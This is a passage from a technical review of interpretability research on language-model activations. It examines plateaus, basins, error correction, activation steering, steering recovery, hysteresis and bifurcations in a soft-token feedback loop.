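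If the output leaves the straight line from A to B, the ratio can even understate the steepness in the middle. At a point halfway along the line but displaced sideways by half the distance between A and B, r responds to movement parallel to the line only half as strongly as it would on the line.

Absolute distances also show plateaus, although they look less flat. Giglemiani and colleagues measured absolute distance after the last layer of GPT-2 small and identified the plateau with the straight section at the start of the curve, before the steep rise. Real activations took more steps to reach a distance of 20 than random ones or combinations of autoencoder features did, so flatness is partly a matter of degree.

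The extent of a plateau also depends on direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first tried to mark its edge with the same response threshold for all directions. Measured by KL divergence, the most and least sensitive directions differed by a factor of up to about 70. The least sensitive directions never reached the threshold, while the most sensitive passed it after a tiny rotation. The researchers therefore switched to a separate threshold for each pair of directions.

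KL divergence exaggerates flatness near the start of a curve, whether or not there is a plateau. It is zero when two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so in a smooth model it starts with a slope of zero and grows at first with the square of the perturbation. If it kept growing this way, its value at 10° would be a sixteenth of its value at 40°. A distance usually grows in proportion to a small perturbation, so it doesn't have this flat start. The flat curves that Heimersheim and Mendel found are therefore convincing mainly because, in their control, the same measure rose at once when the perturbations started from artificial activations.

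The choice of measure can thus make plateaus look flatter than they are, but it doesn't create the boundaries. For the three dissimilar pairs, Janiak and colleagues also plotted the logit difference between the two prompts' top predictions, and its curve was similar to the distance curve. The speed that Finlayson and colleagues used isn't divided by the distance between endpoints, and it also peaks between real activations.

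### Image classifiers stretch space near their boundaries

Plateaus may be a common result of training deep networks to tell things apart. Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, studied networks that classify images. They asked how much a network enlarges a small region of its input space by the time the region reaches a hidden layer. If J is the Jacobian from the input to that layer, the enlargement is

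√det(JᵀJ)

for a network whose hidden layer has at least as many dimensions as the input. For larger images, where the hidden layer has fewer, they used a related quantity that leaves out the directions the network ignores.

In one experiment, they trained a network with a single hidden layer to recognise handwritten digits and blended an image of a 7 into a 6. Before training, the enlargement varied along the path without a clear pattern. After training, it was largest near the middle, where the network's answer changed, and small near the two original images. They found the same pattern in a 34-layer network that classifies photographs of animals and vehicles, with either a smooth activation function or ReLU. In the smooth version, the contrast between the boundary and its surroundings grew from the first to the last of the four successive stages they compared.

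As in language models, the pattern is absent before training, appears between inputs that the network treats differently, and strengthens with depth. The photograph classifier did not stretch the space between three correctly classified images of the same class, much as Qwen2-0.5B gave nearly straight curves for similar prompts.

A language model is a classifier too, with one class for each token in its vocabulary. Training rewards it for making different predictions after "very" than after "in", and for keeping its predictions stable when irrelevant details change. It could do both by stretching the activation space between the two kinds of context and compressing it elsewhere. This explanation does not require superposition, although a network could also correct interference.

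The comparison is limited because the image experiments used small tasks and looked at one- or two-dimensional slices of a much larger space. The pattern also depended on the training method. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found it in a network trained without labels using Barlow Twins, where they took the boundaries from a simple classifier fitted to the network's outputs. They saw no clear pattern with SimCLR, another method that trains without labels, perhaps because SimCLR normalises its outputs.

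Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention two further possibilities. Plateaus could reflect a general robustness that models learn, or a mechanism that returns disturbed activations to the region where activations from real text lie. All these explanations are consistent with a steep boundary between "quiet" and "a", so we can't tell them apart from the shape of that curve. To find out whether plateaus mark individual features, we need to compare different directions around the same activation.

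## Are the flat regions features or attractors?

Plateaus have two leading interpretations. In one, a model represents concepts as directions, called features, and its layers suppress small errors along them. In the other, the layers draw activations into separate regions, or basins. Both could be true, but they make different predictions. If layers correct errors in individual features, a change along one feature should affect the model more than a change of the same size spread over several. If the layers form attractors, activations that start anywhere in a basin should end up in the same place.

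### Why computing in superposition calls for error correction

In the simplest version of superposition, an activation is the sum of the directions of all features present in the text. A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. An absent feature should read as zero, but the present features shift the reading slightly because the directions are not all perpendicular. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, typically have a cosine of about 1/64. If 100 features are present at strength 1, the reading of an absent feature is typically off by √100/64, or about 0.16.

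An error of this size is harmless in a single reading, but a layer that computes new features from such readings passes the errors on. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* points out that these errors can grow exponentially with depth. It solves this by following each computing layer with a layer that shrinks the errors. A network of width d can then compute with roughly d^1.5 features at a time through many layers.

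The S-shaped rule 3x² − 2x³, used earlier to show how gentle layers can make a steep boundary, also shows how such a correction could work. If a layer applies it to each feature's reading, a reading of 1 stays at 1, while 0.16 falls to 0.07, and to 0.01 after a second layer. Suppose an experimenter adds a perturbation of length 0.6. If it points along one absent feature, that feature's reading rises to 0.6, and the rule raises it further. If it is spread evenly over 100 perpendicular features, each reading rises by only 0.06, and the rule reduces this to 0.01. The model responds to the first perturbation but barely to the second, although both have the same length. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this feature-specific error correction.

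The mathematical results apply to features that are either present or absent, with only a few present at once. Whether real features are like this is an open question. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* calls the plateaus in GPT-2 only weak evidence for error correction.

### Comparing single directions with mixtures

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim looked for this effect by comparing pairs of directions with mixtures of each pair. In their main experiments, they rotated the last token's activation at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved, taking the median over 30 short web prompts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this median passes a threshold.

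They make the two directions perpendicular and then rotate towards mixtures of them:

d(φ) = cos φ · d₁ + sin φ · d₂

At φ = 0° this is the first direction alone, at 90° the second, and at 45° an equal mixture. Let α₁ and α₂ be the plateau-breaking angles of the single directions and α that of the mixture. The researchers then find the exponent p that best fits

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

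With the two terms in brackets as coordinates, this equation describes a superellipse, which is a circle at p = 2 and bulges towards a square as p grows. Dividing by each direction's own plateau-breaking angle removes any difference in sensitivity between the two, so p only reflects how the mixtures compare with the single directions. If each single direction breaks the plateau at 30°, the equal mixture breaks it at these angles:

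| p | Plateau-breaking angle of the equal mixture |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30° |
| 2.3 | 31.5° |
| 3 | 34° |
| Infinite | 45° |

At p = 2, the response depends on a weighted sum of squares, w₁x² + w₂y², where x and y are the sizes of the perturbation along the two directions. For a mixture of length 1, this sum is w₁cos²φ + w₂sin²φ, which lies between w₁ and w₂. No mixture can be less sensitive than both single directions, so the two directions are not special to the model. Feature-specific error correction requires mixtures to be less sensitive, which means p > 2.

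The contrastive directions in the experiment are differences in mean activation between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They cover 14 concepts (including gender and wealth), ten natural languages and nine programming languages. The researchers also tested features from a sparse autoencoder and directions from MELBO, a method that searches for the perturbations with the largest effect on later layers. The three controls were random directions, the directions in which activations vary most (found by principal component analysis, or PCA), and averaged differences between randomly paired activations. The last control is the strictest, with realistic statistics but no shared concept.

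| Directions | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 |
| Autoencoder features | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 |
| Random differences | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 |
| PCA | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 |

The evidence is strongest for the contrastive directions, whose interval lies well above those of all three controls. The interval for MELBO overlaps the controls' intervals. When the researchers gradually rotated 40 contrastive pairs towards random directions, the median p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. The mean for contrastive directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 in every variation they tried, including five other models, other layers and other measures of the response.

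The effect is consistent but small. At the median p of 2.30, if single directions break the plateau at 30°, an equal mixture of them breaks it only 1.5° later. The true effect may be larger, because the directions tested may not match the model's features exactly. In a toy network that removes noise from features in superposition, the true feature directions gave a p between 3 and 3.4, and directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true ones gave 2.3 to 2.6. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put little weight on the exact values, because the network has only two layers and an unusual activation function.

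### What an exponent above 2 can and cannot show

The result also depends on the response threshold. When the researchers first tried a single threshold for all directions, most of the superellipse fits were ill-defined.

A very low threshold would be misleading even with perfect fits. For a small enough perturbation v, a smooth response is nearly linear, so the output moves by Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives. The squared distance is vᵀJᵀJv, a weighted sum of squares, so p is 2 for features and random directions alike, unless the response starts with a slope of exactly zero. The final threshold is half of the highest response that the less sensitive direction in each pair reaches. p remained above 2 when the researchers halved or doubled this threshold.

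An exponent p above 2 doesn't require superposition. Suppose a model has just two features, on perpendicular directions, and its later layers apply 3x² − 2x³ to each one separately. A perturbation along either direction alone moves the output by 0.5 when its length reaches 0.5. A perturbation that mixes the two directions equally must reach a length of 0.57 to move the output as far, which corresponds to p ≈ 3.1. This model has no interference to correct, and its p is above 2 because it responds to each direction separately through an S-shaped function.

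The measured exponents therefore show that later layers respond differently to the contrastive directions than to mixtures of them, but not that this difference serves to remove interference. A high exponent also isn't enough to identify a feature. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for the directions with the highest p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

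### Not every sum of features has a plateau

If layers correct each feature separately, an artificial activation built from a few features should also have a plateau. Heimersheim and Mendel predicted this for real activations with a few features added or removed. In GPT-2 small, Giglemiani and colleagues replaced every feature. They used a sparse autoencoder to break real activations into features, about 21 on average, then swapped each feature for another at the same strength and added up the new features. In one version, the replacements were active about as often as the originals. Another version also imitated the angles between the strongest feature and the others.

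The second version gave results close to those for real activations. When the researchers moved a real activation towards another real one, the response was steepest after 20.6 units of length on average. The average was 21.7 units for targets of the second version, 24.8 for the first version and 26.2 for random points. Much of the gap between the two versions arose because their targets were at different distances from the starting activation. As a share of the distance to the target, the steepest points were almost the same, at 56% and 57%.

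The artificial activations behaved less like real ones when used as starting points. The second version had plateaus about as weak as those around random points, and the first version had even weaker ones. Errors in the autoencoder do not explain this, because its reconstructions of real activations did have plateaus.

Features produced clear plateaus in combinations taken from real text, but not in these artificial combinations. This is evidence against the simplest theory, in which the layers correct every feature independently. However, the features the autoencoder found may not be the ones GPT-2 uses, and the experiment covers only one layer of one small model.

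### Barriers between real activations

Finlayson and colleagues looked for regions instead of directions. On their circles through two real activations, each activation usually lies in a valley of the speed curve, on one side of the velocity barrier. They call such a valley a basin. Inside it, the layers spread neighbouring points apart less than elsewhere on the circle.

The barriers were typically missing between artificial activations. The researchers made Gaussian activations by sampling from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and shuffled activations by taking each coordinate from a different real activation. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a random real pair has a higher barrier than a random artificial pair, with 0.5 being chance.

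| Compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian activations | 0.963 | 0.984 | 0.938 |
| Shuffled activations | 0.980 | 0.996 | 0.986 |

These numbers are high, and the controls rule out simple explanations based on the mean and covariance of activations. But the results don't show what the barriers separate. The real activations came from random tokens in random documents, so most pairs probably called for different predictions. Two artificial activations may both lead to similar, generic outputs, which would leave little for a barrier to separate. Comparing real pairs that lead to the same prediction would help determine whether the barriers separate different predictions.

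Finlayson and colleagues also measured how the length of activations changes from layer to layer. Real activations usually grow moderately, while artificial ones shrink in many layers. After further layers, the artificial activations grow at a rate closer to that of the real ones. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model moves unnatural activations towards more natural regions. But every layer also adds its own update to the residual stream, so the artificial part may just make up a shrinking share of the total. A similar growth rate therefore doesn't show that the activations themselves have become similar.

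### Does it help to steer into a basin?

The same method reveals basins along steering directions. Finlayson and colleagues averaged the layer 16 activations of Llama 3.1 8B separately for English, Chinese and Greek Wikipedia texts, and used the differences between these averages as steering vectors. They then measured how layers 16 to 19 stretch the space around individual activations along these vectors. They found one basin per language, the largest for English, and each activation lay in the basin of its own language. As they rotated an activation from the English basin to the Chinese one, the model's top prediction changed from English to Chinese.

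If steering works by moving activations between basins, a fixed steering strength will sometimes fall short of the target basin or overshoot it. The researchers therefore chose the strength that moved each activation to the point of lowest speed in the next basin. If the only other basin lay in the opposite direction, they did not steer, because the model was often already producing Chinese in those cases. If they found no second basin, which happened in less than 0.5% of cases, they used a fixed strength.

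They compared this method with three others on 10,000 tokens from English Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web text. "Untuned" steering adds the plain difference between the two averages. "Tuned" steering uses the single strength that worked best on 1,000 other Wikipedia activations. "Oracle" steering uses the best strength for each token, found by trying different strengths on that token, so it shows the best possible result. The percentages below do not add up to 100 because some tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language.

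| Measure | Test text | Untuned | Tuned | Basin | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top token is Chinese | Wikipedia | 59.2 | 68.1 | 69.1 | 79.1 |
| Top token is Chinese | Web | 58.6 | 74.8 | 77.9 | 82.4 |
| Top token is in another language | Wikipedia | 17.2 | 11.2 | 10.6 | 4.4 |
| Top token is in another language | Web | 18.7 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Probability of Chinese tokens | Wikipedia | 61.6 | 69.5 | 70.7 | 73.2 |
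| Probability of Chinese tokens | Web | 63.8 | 77.6 | 79.5 | 80.3 |
| Probability of tokens in another language | Wikipedia | 20.1 | 13.8 | 12.8 | 9.4 |
| Probability of tokens in another language | Web | 21.5 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 7.7 |

Aiming for the basin beat steering at a tuned fixed strength on every measure, and all the differences were statistically significant. On Wikipedia, the share of Chinese top tokens rose by only 1 percentage point, closing less than a tenth of the gap between tuned steering and the oracle. On other web text it rose by 3 points, closing about two-fifths of the gap.

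This is better evidence than a map of basins, because the basins were used to predict which strengths would work before anyone looked at the output. But the method was not compared with another that adapts to each activation. A fixed strength turns short activations further than long ones, so rotating every activation by the same angle might produce some of the same gain. The test also covers only one steering direction in one model.

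### Adjacent layers partly undo each other's work

Both interpretations of plateaus assume that later layers can cancel a change made earlier. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that this happens even without a perturbation. They compared the updates that different layers add to the residual stream, over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, the updates of adjacent layers partly opposed each other, with an average cosine of about −0.2. This pattern did not appear between layers further apart. It was absent early in training and grew stronger as training went on.

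The researchers scaled one layer's update to between zero and twice its normal size to test whether the next layer responds directly to it. The next layer's opposition grew almost in proportion to the size of the update.

They also examined how a layer responds to small changes in its input. If the layer's response to a change along some direction includes λ times that change, then 1 + λ times the change remains along that direction afterwards. The layer removes the change when λ is −1 and amplifies it by half when λ is 0.5. The values of λ clustered near −1 and 0.5 for the 50 directions that contributed most to the previous layer's update, which together accounted for at least 15% of the update's variance. Where adjacent layers did not oppose each other, λ clustered near zero.

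Patrawala and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that one layer activates several candidate features and the next removes those that do not fit the context. For example, after the digits "202" in "1,808,202", one layer might activate "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only one of them.

The mechanism probably isn't the main cause of plateaus. GPT-2 and Phi are the two families without it, and GPT-2 has clear plateaus. A correction proportional to the change would also lower the slope of a response curve without producing a sharp edge, because it removes the same fraction of large and small changes. An edge could form if the correction reached a limit. Patrawala and colleagues found that it starts to weaken once the earlier update is more than twice its normal size, and they suggest this may be why steering often needs large strengths.

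### Sharp edges do not require discrete concepts

Janiak and colleagues suggested that plateaus reflect differences in meaning, and Shinkle and Heimersheim hope that plateaus could help researchers discover features. But plateaus on either side of a boundary do not necessarily correspond to separate concepts, because a continuous quantity can produce the same pattern if the model uses it to make a sharp decision.

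Suppose a model represents the temperature of a room as a continuous quantity z, in degrees Celsius, and has to describe the room as "warm" or "cold". Its later layers compute the log-odds of "warm" as 4(z − 18), so the probability of "warm" rises from 10% to 90% within 1.1 degrees. If an experimenter moves z from 5 to 30, any late activation that follows this probability has two plateaus with a sharp boundary at 18 degrees, while the early activation still represents every temperature in between. If the model instead had to judge whether the room was hot enough for a sauna, the boundary would move to a much higher temperature, which would show that it comes from the decision and not from the way the model stores the temperature.

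KL divergence can itself create an edge. Giglemiani and colleagues found that it rises in a step-like curve even when they perturb the activation just before the unembedding, where no later layer can correct the perturbation.

Barriers are also too common for each one to mark a boundary between broad concepts. Finlayson and colleagues found them between most random pairs of real activations, even though the texts were mostly in English. The English basin therefore can't be one undivided region containing all English activations. It appears on slices through single activations, along the directions that separate languages. Such a slice shows how far an experimenter can change the language of that activation before the later layers respond strongly, but not whether two English activations share a basin.

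### Contraction over a few layers is not an attractor

Strictly, an attractor is a set of states that a system approaches when it applies the same update repeatedly. A single forward pass does not do this. A weaker claim is that the layers bring nearby activations closer together. A valley in the speed curve doesn't show this either, only that the speed is lower there than elsewhere on the circle. If a block triples distances at the barrier and increases them by 20% in the valley, two activations in the valley still move apart.

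Real contraction can also leave large differences after a few layers. If each of four layers reduced the distance between two activations by 20%, 41% of the original distance would remain, and later layers could increase it again. The clearest evidence of contraction comes from GPT-2 Large, where Shinkle and Heimersheim saw evenly spaced points between two prompts move towards the two ends over successive layers. An attractor would produce the same movement at first, but the process stops at the last layer.

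Researchers use "basin" in different senses. *There are walls in language models*, a small study of Gemma 3 27B, describes clusters of activations as basins but explicitly not as attractors.

In one experiment, Finlayson and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B Instruct why the sky is blue and steered only the first token of the response into a basin associated with refusals. The model refused to answer, and its later activations fell into the refusal basin without further steering. However, the refusal was by then part of the model's input, so the text could have kept the activations there. Generation feeds each output token back into the model, so it can have strict attractors, but the valleys in a single forward pass are not evidence that it does.

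### Are features still linear directions?

Plateaus are compatible with the view that models represent concepts as directions. A simple classifier can read a concept from a direction even if the later layers respond to movement along that direction like a step function. But plateaus contradict the stronger assumption that moving twice as far along a direction always has twice the effect.

The superellipse test even favours directions, because the same contrastive directions stood out in a median over 30 unrelated prompts, and the result held in six models. We would have less reason to expect this if every region of activation space had its own set of meaningful directions. *In search of natural features* develops the idea into a score for how strongly a model corrects errors in a given structure.

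The evidence is less favourable to the idea that an activation is just a sum of independent features. The artificial sums in GPT-2 lacked clear plateaus, and Gaussian and shuffled activations in larger models lacked barriers, although their basic statistics were realistic. Some structure in how features occur together must affect how later layers respond. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) allows for this by dividing activation space into regions and representing each activation by its region and its position along a few directions within that region. Features could then still be directions, but their meaning could differ between regions.

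Patrawala and colleagues point out that a feature found at one layer may be one that the next layer removes, because adjacent layers make corrections. Finding a feature at a single layer therefore doesn't show that the model goes on to use it.

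## When does a model have several stable states or depend on its history?

A single forward pass with a fixed input cannot show hysteresis, because hysteresis requires something that carries over from one setting to the next. The model calculates every activation afresh from the tokens, the weights and the intervention strength, so a run at a steering strength of 2 gives the same output whether the previous run used a strength of 1 or 3. Apart from rounding errors, sweeping the strength up and then down traces the same curve twice, however steep the curve is.

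### What carries over during generation

A model's earlier output can affect its later output because each token it generates becomes part of its input. Most software also caches the keys and values of earlier tokens, the vectors that attention reads, to avoid recalculating them. If a researcher steers the model while it processes a token and then stops, the cached vectors for that token still include the effect of the steering.

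The text alone is enough to produce hysteresis. Suppose a model writes each sentence in English or Chinese, and the log-odds that the next sentence is in Chinese are

log-odds = α + 4m

where α is the steering strength and m is 1 if the last sentence was in Chinese and −1 if it was in English. If the model always picks the more likely language and α is 0, it stays in the language it started in. Now suppose a researcher raises α slowly while the model keeps writing. The text changes from English to Chinese when α passes 4. When the researcher lowers α again, the text stays Chinese until α falls below −4.

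If the model samples the language instead, each sentence at α = 0 has a 1.8% chance of switching languages, so a language lasts about 56 sentences on average. So neither language is permanently stable, just as random fluctuations eventually reverse a finite magnet's direction of magnetization.

Most steering experiments could not detect this kind of hysteresis, because researchers generate a fresh response from the same prompt at each strength. In the example, the output from an English prompt would switch only at α = 4, whether the researcher tried the strengths in rising or falling order. To find the second switch, the researcher would have to change α partway through a text.

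### What remains after steering stops

Steering can affect a response long after the steering stops. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) steered OLMo 3 7B at only the last token of the prompt, towards refusing harmful requests. The model wrote "Sorry" and went on to refuse without further steering. Steering only the first few tokens kept most of the effect of steering the whole response and did less damage to the model's general abilities.

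Liu tested what happens after steering stops for two of the neurons described earlier, one that makes Llama-3.1-8B multiply instead of add and one that makes Qwen3-4B answer in Chinese. Once steering stopped, Llama multiplied on only 8% to 33% of prompts, but Qwen still wrote Chinese on 83% to 100%.

To find out why the Chinese persisted, Liu gave the unsteered model an opening that was already in Chinese. It continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts, compared with 0 of 12 with the usual English opening. The cache held no trace of steering in this control, so the text alone was enough to keep the model writing in Chinese. Liu concludes that the persistence comes from the context and not from a state that the neuron holds.

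The output still depends on history here, since the same prompt without steering leads to one of two languages depending on the opening. But any model that tends to continue a text in its existing language has this kind of history dependence, and it doesn't require two stable states inside a forward pass. The same control would help interpret the refusal-basin experiment by Finlayson and colleagues.

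The two behaviours may differ because a Chinese opening strongly indicates the language of the next sentence, while a product in place of a sum is a weaker clue to what to calculate next. However, Liu tested them in different models and on few prompts, so the contrast may not come from the behaviours alone.

Steering might also become self-sustaining within a single pass. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers added a steering vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one, keeping all other changes made by the layers in between. If those layers had already moved the activation into another basin, the effect on the answer should have survived the subtraction.

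In all 14 cases, seven directions in each of two models, the effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network. The earliest blocks where subtraction left much of the effect were 22 to 24 in the Qwen model and 18 to 25 in the Llama model. So for most of the pass, the effect depended on the added vector still being present. The test may somewhat underestimate persistence, because subtracting the whole vector would push the activation too far in the opposite direction if the intermediate layers had already removed part of it.

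How long a disturbance lasts also depends on how much text the system keeps. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) repeatedly fed GPT-4o-mini its own output. Inserting 400 tokens led to a lasting change in about 36% of runs when the loop kept only the latest 12,000 characters, and in about half when it kept everything.

### Longer delays near the edge

Physicists often look for slow responses near a transition, and Liu found a similar slowing. The onset time is the number of generated tokens by which half of the prompts show the behaviour. For the language neuron, it fell from 96 tokens to 24, 8, 3 and then 1 as the alignment between the activation and the neuron's output vector rose from 0.20 to 0.28. Below about 0.18, the model did not switch. For the multiplication neuron, by contrast, the product never appeared within the first six tokens at any of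 13 steering strengths, and stronger steering did not make it appear before the eighth token.

Liu interprets the growing delay as a sign of a continuous transition instead of a switch with hysteresis. To estimate where the edge lies, Liu fitted a power law to the delays,

onset time ∝ (alignment − c)^(−z)

and obtained c ≈ 0.15. Liu cautions that the formula only describes the data and that the exponent z should not be treated as universal. In physics, a universal exponent is one that many different systems share, and it would be much stronger evidence of a phase transition.

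The delays do not need a transition at all. Suppose that at each token, a fixed share q of the prompts that have not yet switched do so. The onset times then correspond to these values:

| Onset time (tokens) | q | Log-odds of q |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.7% | −4.9 |
| 24 | 2.8% | −3.5 |
| 8 | 8.3% | −2.4 |
| 3 | 21% | −1.3 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 |

The log-odds rise by 1.1 to 1.4 from each row to the next. If the five alignments were evenly spaced, the log-odds follow a nearly straight line, the same smooth relation that Bigelow and colleagues found for steering. Extending the line by one more step gives an onset time of roughly 340 tokens, so a shorter test would show no switch. The edge at 0.18 could therefore partly reflect how long the researcher waited.

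### Recovery while steering continues

Models sometimes recover from steering while it continues. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* examines this in five models. The researchers asked 38 everyday questions, such as how to calculate a probability, and steered every generated token towards an unrelated feature from a sparse autoencoder. A judge model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each response into separate attempts wherever it found an explicit restart, such as "wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt from 0 to 100.

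In one example, the researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B towards body positions while it explained probability. It began by writing about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. Across 4,877 steered responses, this model restarted in 7.4% and recovered, meaning that its last attempt was better than its first, in 3.8%. The other four models, all smaller, recovered in less than 1% of responses. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 responses.

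These rates count only recoveries that the model announces. The researchers also tried a judge for gradual returns to the topic, but dropped it because it gave high scores to many responses that a human rater did not consider recoveries.

To look for a mechanism, the researchers identified 26 features whose activity differed between matching and mismatched pairs of questions and answers. Setting these features to zero during steering reduced the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while doing the same to random features with similar activity did not reduce it (4.2%). This is reasonable evidence that the 26 features contribute to restarts, although most restarts still happened when they were set to zero.

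A check on 20 new questions gave a much weaker result. When the researchers removed all 26 features, the recovery rate fell from 5.0% to 3.8%, or from 12 recoveries to 9, with about 240 responses in each condition. About half of the features were no more active in off-topic text than in on-topic text, so the set does not simply detect off-topic text.

Another control tested whether off-topic text alone can trigger a restart. The researchers took the opening of a steered, off-topic response and had the unsteered model continue it as its own answer. The unsteered model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the opening, and about 95% of these restarts improved the answer. The steered model restarted in only 2% to 3% of comparable responses, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, without any internal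 mechanism that detects the steering. The gap in restart rates is partly due to selection, because the researchers needed long off-topic openings and so left out questions on which the steered model had recovered early.

The second control tested whether on-topic text explains why the model stays on topic after a restart. The researchers scored three kinds of steered continuation for 447 recoveries:

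| What came before the continuation | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.7 |
| On-topic text from an unsteered run, of matched length | 30.4 |
| The model's own restart | 54.5 |

On-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement over the first row. The researchers suggest that the rest may come from the wording of the restart or from internal mechanisms it activates. Selection may also explain some of it. The paper defines a recovery as a restart that improved the answer, so the third row contains only successes, while the second includes continuations that went badly.

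A steered response can recover from derailment while α stays constant, so a derailed answer is not always stable. This recovery doesn't show that the model has two stable internal states and moves from one to the other. In the sentence example above, random sampling would also occasionally return the text to its first language at constant α.

### A loop that is a true dynamical system

Bifurcation theory is difficult to apply to ordinary generation because the text keeps growing, so the model never applies the same update to the same kind of state twice. Jones avoided this problem by keeping the prompt fixed and feeding back a single vector. Most of this work uses Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, in which the vector has 896 entries.

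The model reads a 37-token prompt followed by one input vector x, and calculates the probability p_t of every possible next token t. Instead of choosing a token, Jones averages the embeddings e_t of all tokens, weighted by these probabilities:

F(x) = Σ_t p_t(x) e_t

A token's embedding is the vector that the model normally looks up for it. The average, called a soft token, replaces x after the same prompt, and the calculation repeats. The experimenter can vary the temperature T of the softmax and the strength α of a steering vector at layer 12. In the main experiments, the steering vector is the mean activation for eight philosophical sentences minus the mean for eight neutral ones. Jones scales it so that α = 0.07 adds a vector 7% as long as a typical activation.

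The loop can settle into a cycle. In a two-step cycle, for example, the most probable token alternates between "is" and "it", and the vector returns to exactly the same value every second step. The loop can also be chaotic. The Lyapunov exponent λ measures how fast two nearly identical states move apart, with their distance growing on average as

distance after n steps ≈ initial distance × e^(λn)

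A negative λ means small differences die out. At λ = 0.3, they grow by 35% per step, so a difference of one millionth grows to about 1 after 46 steps. Jones called a setting chaotic if λ was above 0.001 and the loop had not settled into a cycle of up to 32 steps. About 30% of the settings on one detailed map of α and T met this criterion. In a random sample of these, 74% remained chaotic for 100,000 steps, and the rest eventually settled into cycles.

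The derivative of F shows where the growth comes from. Qwen2.5-0.5B uses the same matrix for its embeddings and its unembedding, so

derivative of F = (1/T) × C × J

J describes how the model's final activation responds to a change in x. C is the covariance of the token embeddings under the next-token probabilities. When one token has nearly all the probability, C is close to zero and small differences disappear. A small change in the logits moves the average embedding a long way when several tokens with different embeddings share the probability. High temperatures also suppress the growth of small differences, through the factor 1/T, so chaos is most common at moderate temperatures.

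### Folds and period doubling in the loop

At a temperature of about 0.77, the "is it" cycle meets an unstable cycle and both vanish when α reaches 0.0627983. This is a fold, like the one in the tanh example. Just beyond it, the loop still slows down where the cycle used to be. If u is the position along the direction in which the cycle loses stability, and ε is the distance of α from the fold, one round of the former cycle changes u approximately as follows:

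u → u + aε + bu²

Jones calculated a and b from the network's derivatives, without fitting them to observed trajectories. Beyond the fold, aε and bu² have the same sign, so no value of u stays fixed, but each round moves the state very little near u = 0. Crossing the whole slow region takes about π/√(abε) rounds when ε is small. At this fold, the loop took 14 rounds at ε = 0.0001 and 144 at ε = 0.000003, as the formula for u predicts.

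Jones then found four new folds and wrote down predictions before running the trajectories. In 42 of 48 cases, the measured number of rounds was within one round of the prediction. All six misses occurred at one fold, where the loop crossed the slow region 3% to 5% faster than predicted.

This is strong evidence for folds, but the total of 42 looks slightly better than the results of the tests Jones had planned. In the first stage, the main forecast applied the formula round by round and was right in 23 of 24 cases. An approximation that treats the motion as continuous was right in all 24, so Jones made it the main forecast for the second stage, where it was right in 18 of 24. The total counts the approximation's results in both stages. Both stages failed the criterion set in advance, which required every forecast to be within one round. Some first-stage forecasts were also easy to get right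 because they were for five rounds or fewer.

A simple fold is unlikely to explain Liu's delays. Near a fold, the delay grows as one over the square root of the distance from the edge. If the edge is at Liu's estimate of 0.15, raising the alignment from 0.20 to 0.28 should shorten the delay by a factor of only 1.6, but the measured onset time fell by a factor of 96. The square-root law is reliable only close to the edge, however.

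Period doubling is another kind of bifurcation, in which a cycle becomes unstable and a cycle twice as long replaces it. In Jones's loop, a 3-step cycle that writes "The existence" after a blank line doubles to 6, then 12, 24 and so on, until the loop becomes chaotic. The most probable tokens can stay the same through these doublings while their probabilities alternate.

The intervals of α between successive doublings shrink, and in a broad class of systems the ratio of each interval to the next approaches 4.6692, known as Feigenbaum's constant. Jones's last measured ratios were 4.6618, 4.6673 and 4.6688. This agreement is much harder to explain as a measurement accident than a single steep curve would be.

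### Two stable cycles at the same setting

In the coexistence proof mentioned earlier, Jones used interval arithmetic to show that the "is it" cycle and the three-step "The existence" cycle both exist at α = 0.06468 and a temperature of about 0.71, and that each attracts nearby states. Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges guaranteed to contain the exact values, so rounding errors cannot invalidate the result. The proof covers the full network with its stored weights. It guarantees attraction only from extremely close starting points, so it doesn't show how large each basin is.

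Numerical experiments suggest that coexistence is common in this part of the map. Jones ran the loop from several starting points, and also swept across the map, starting each run from the final state of its neighbour. Both families of cycles appeared at 9,675 of 49,152 settings, about a fifth. At these settings, the text the loop ends up writing depends on where it started, so such a sweep can give different results depending on its direction.

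The loop is thus bistable in the strict sense, but its stable states are cycles of the whole loop, not attractors within a single pass. The bifurcations don't depend on the steering vector having a meaning. In one test, 6.8% of settings were chaotic with the philosophy direction, compared with 7.6% to 12.5% with three random directions of the same length.

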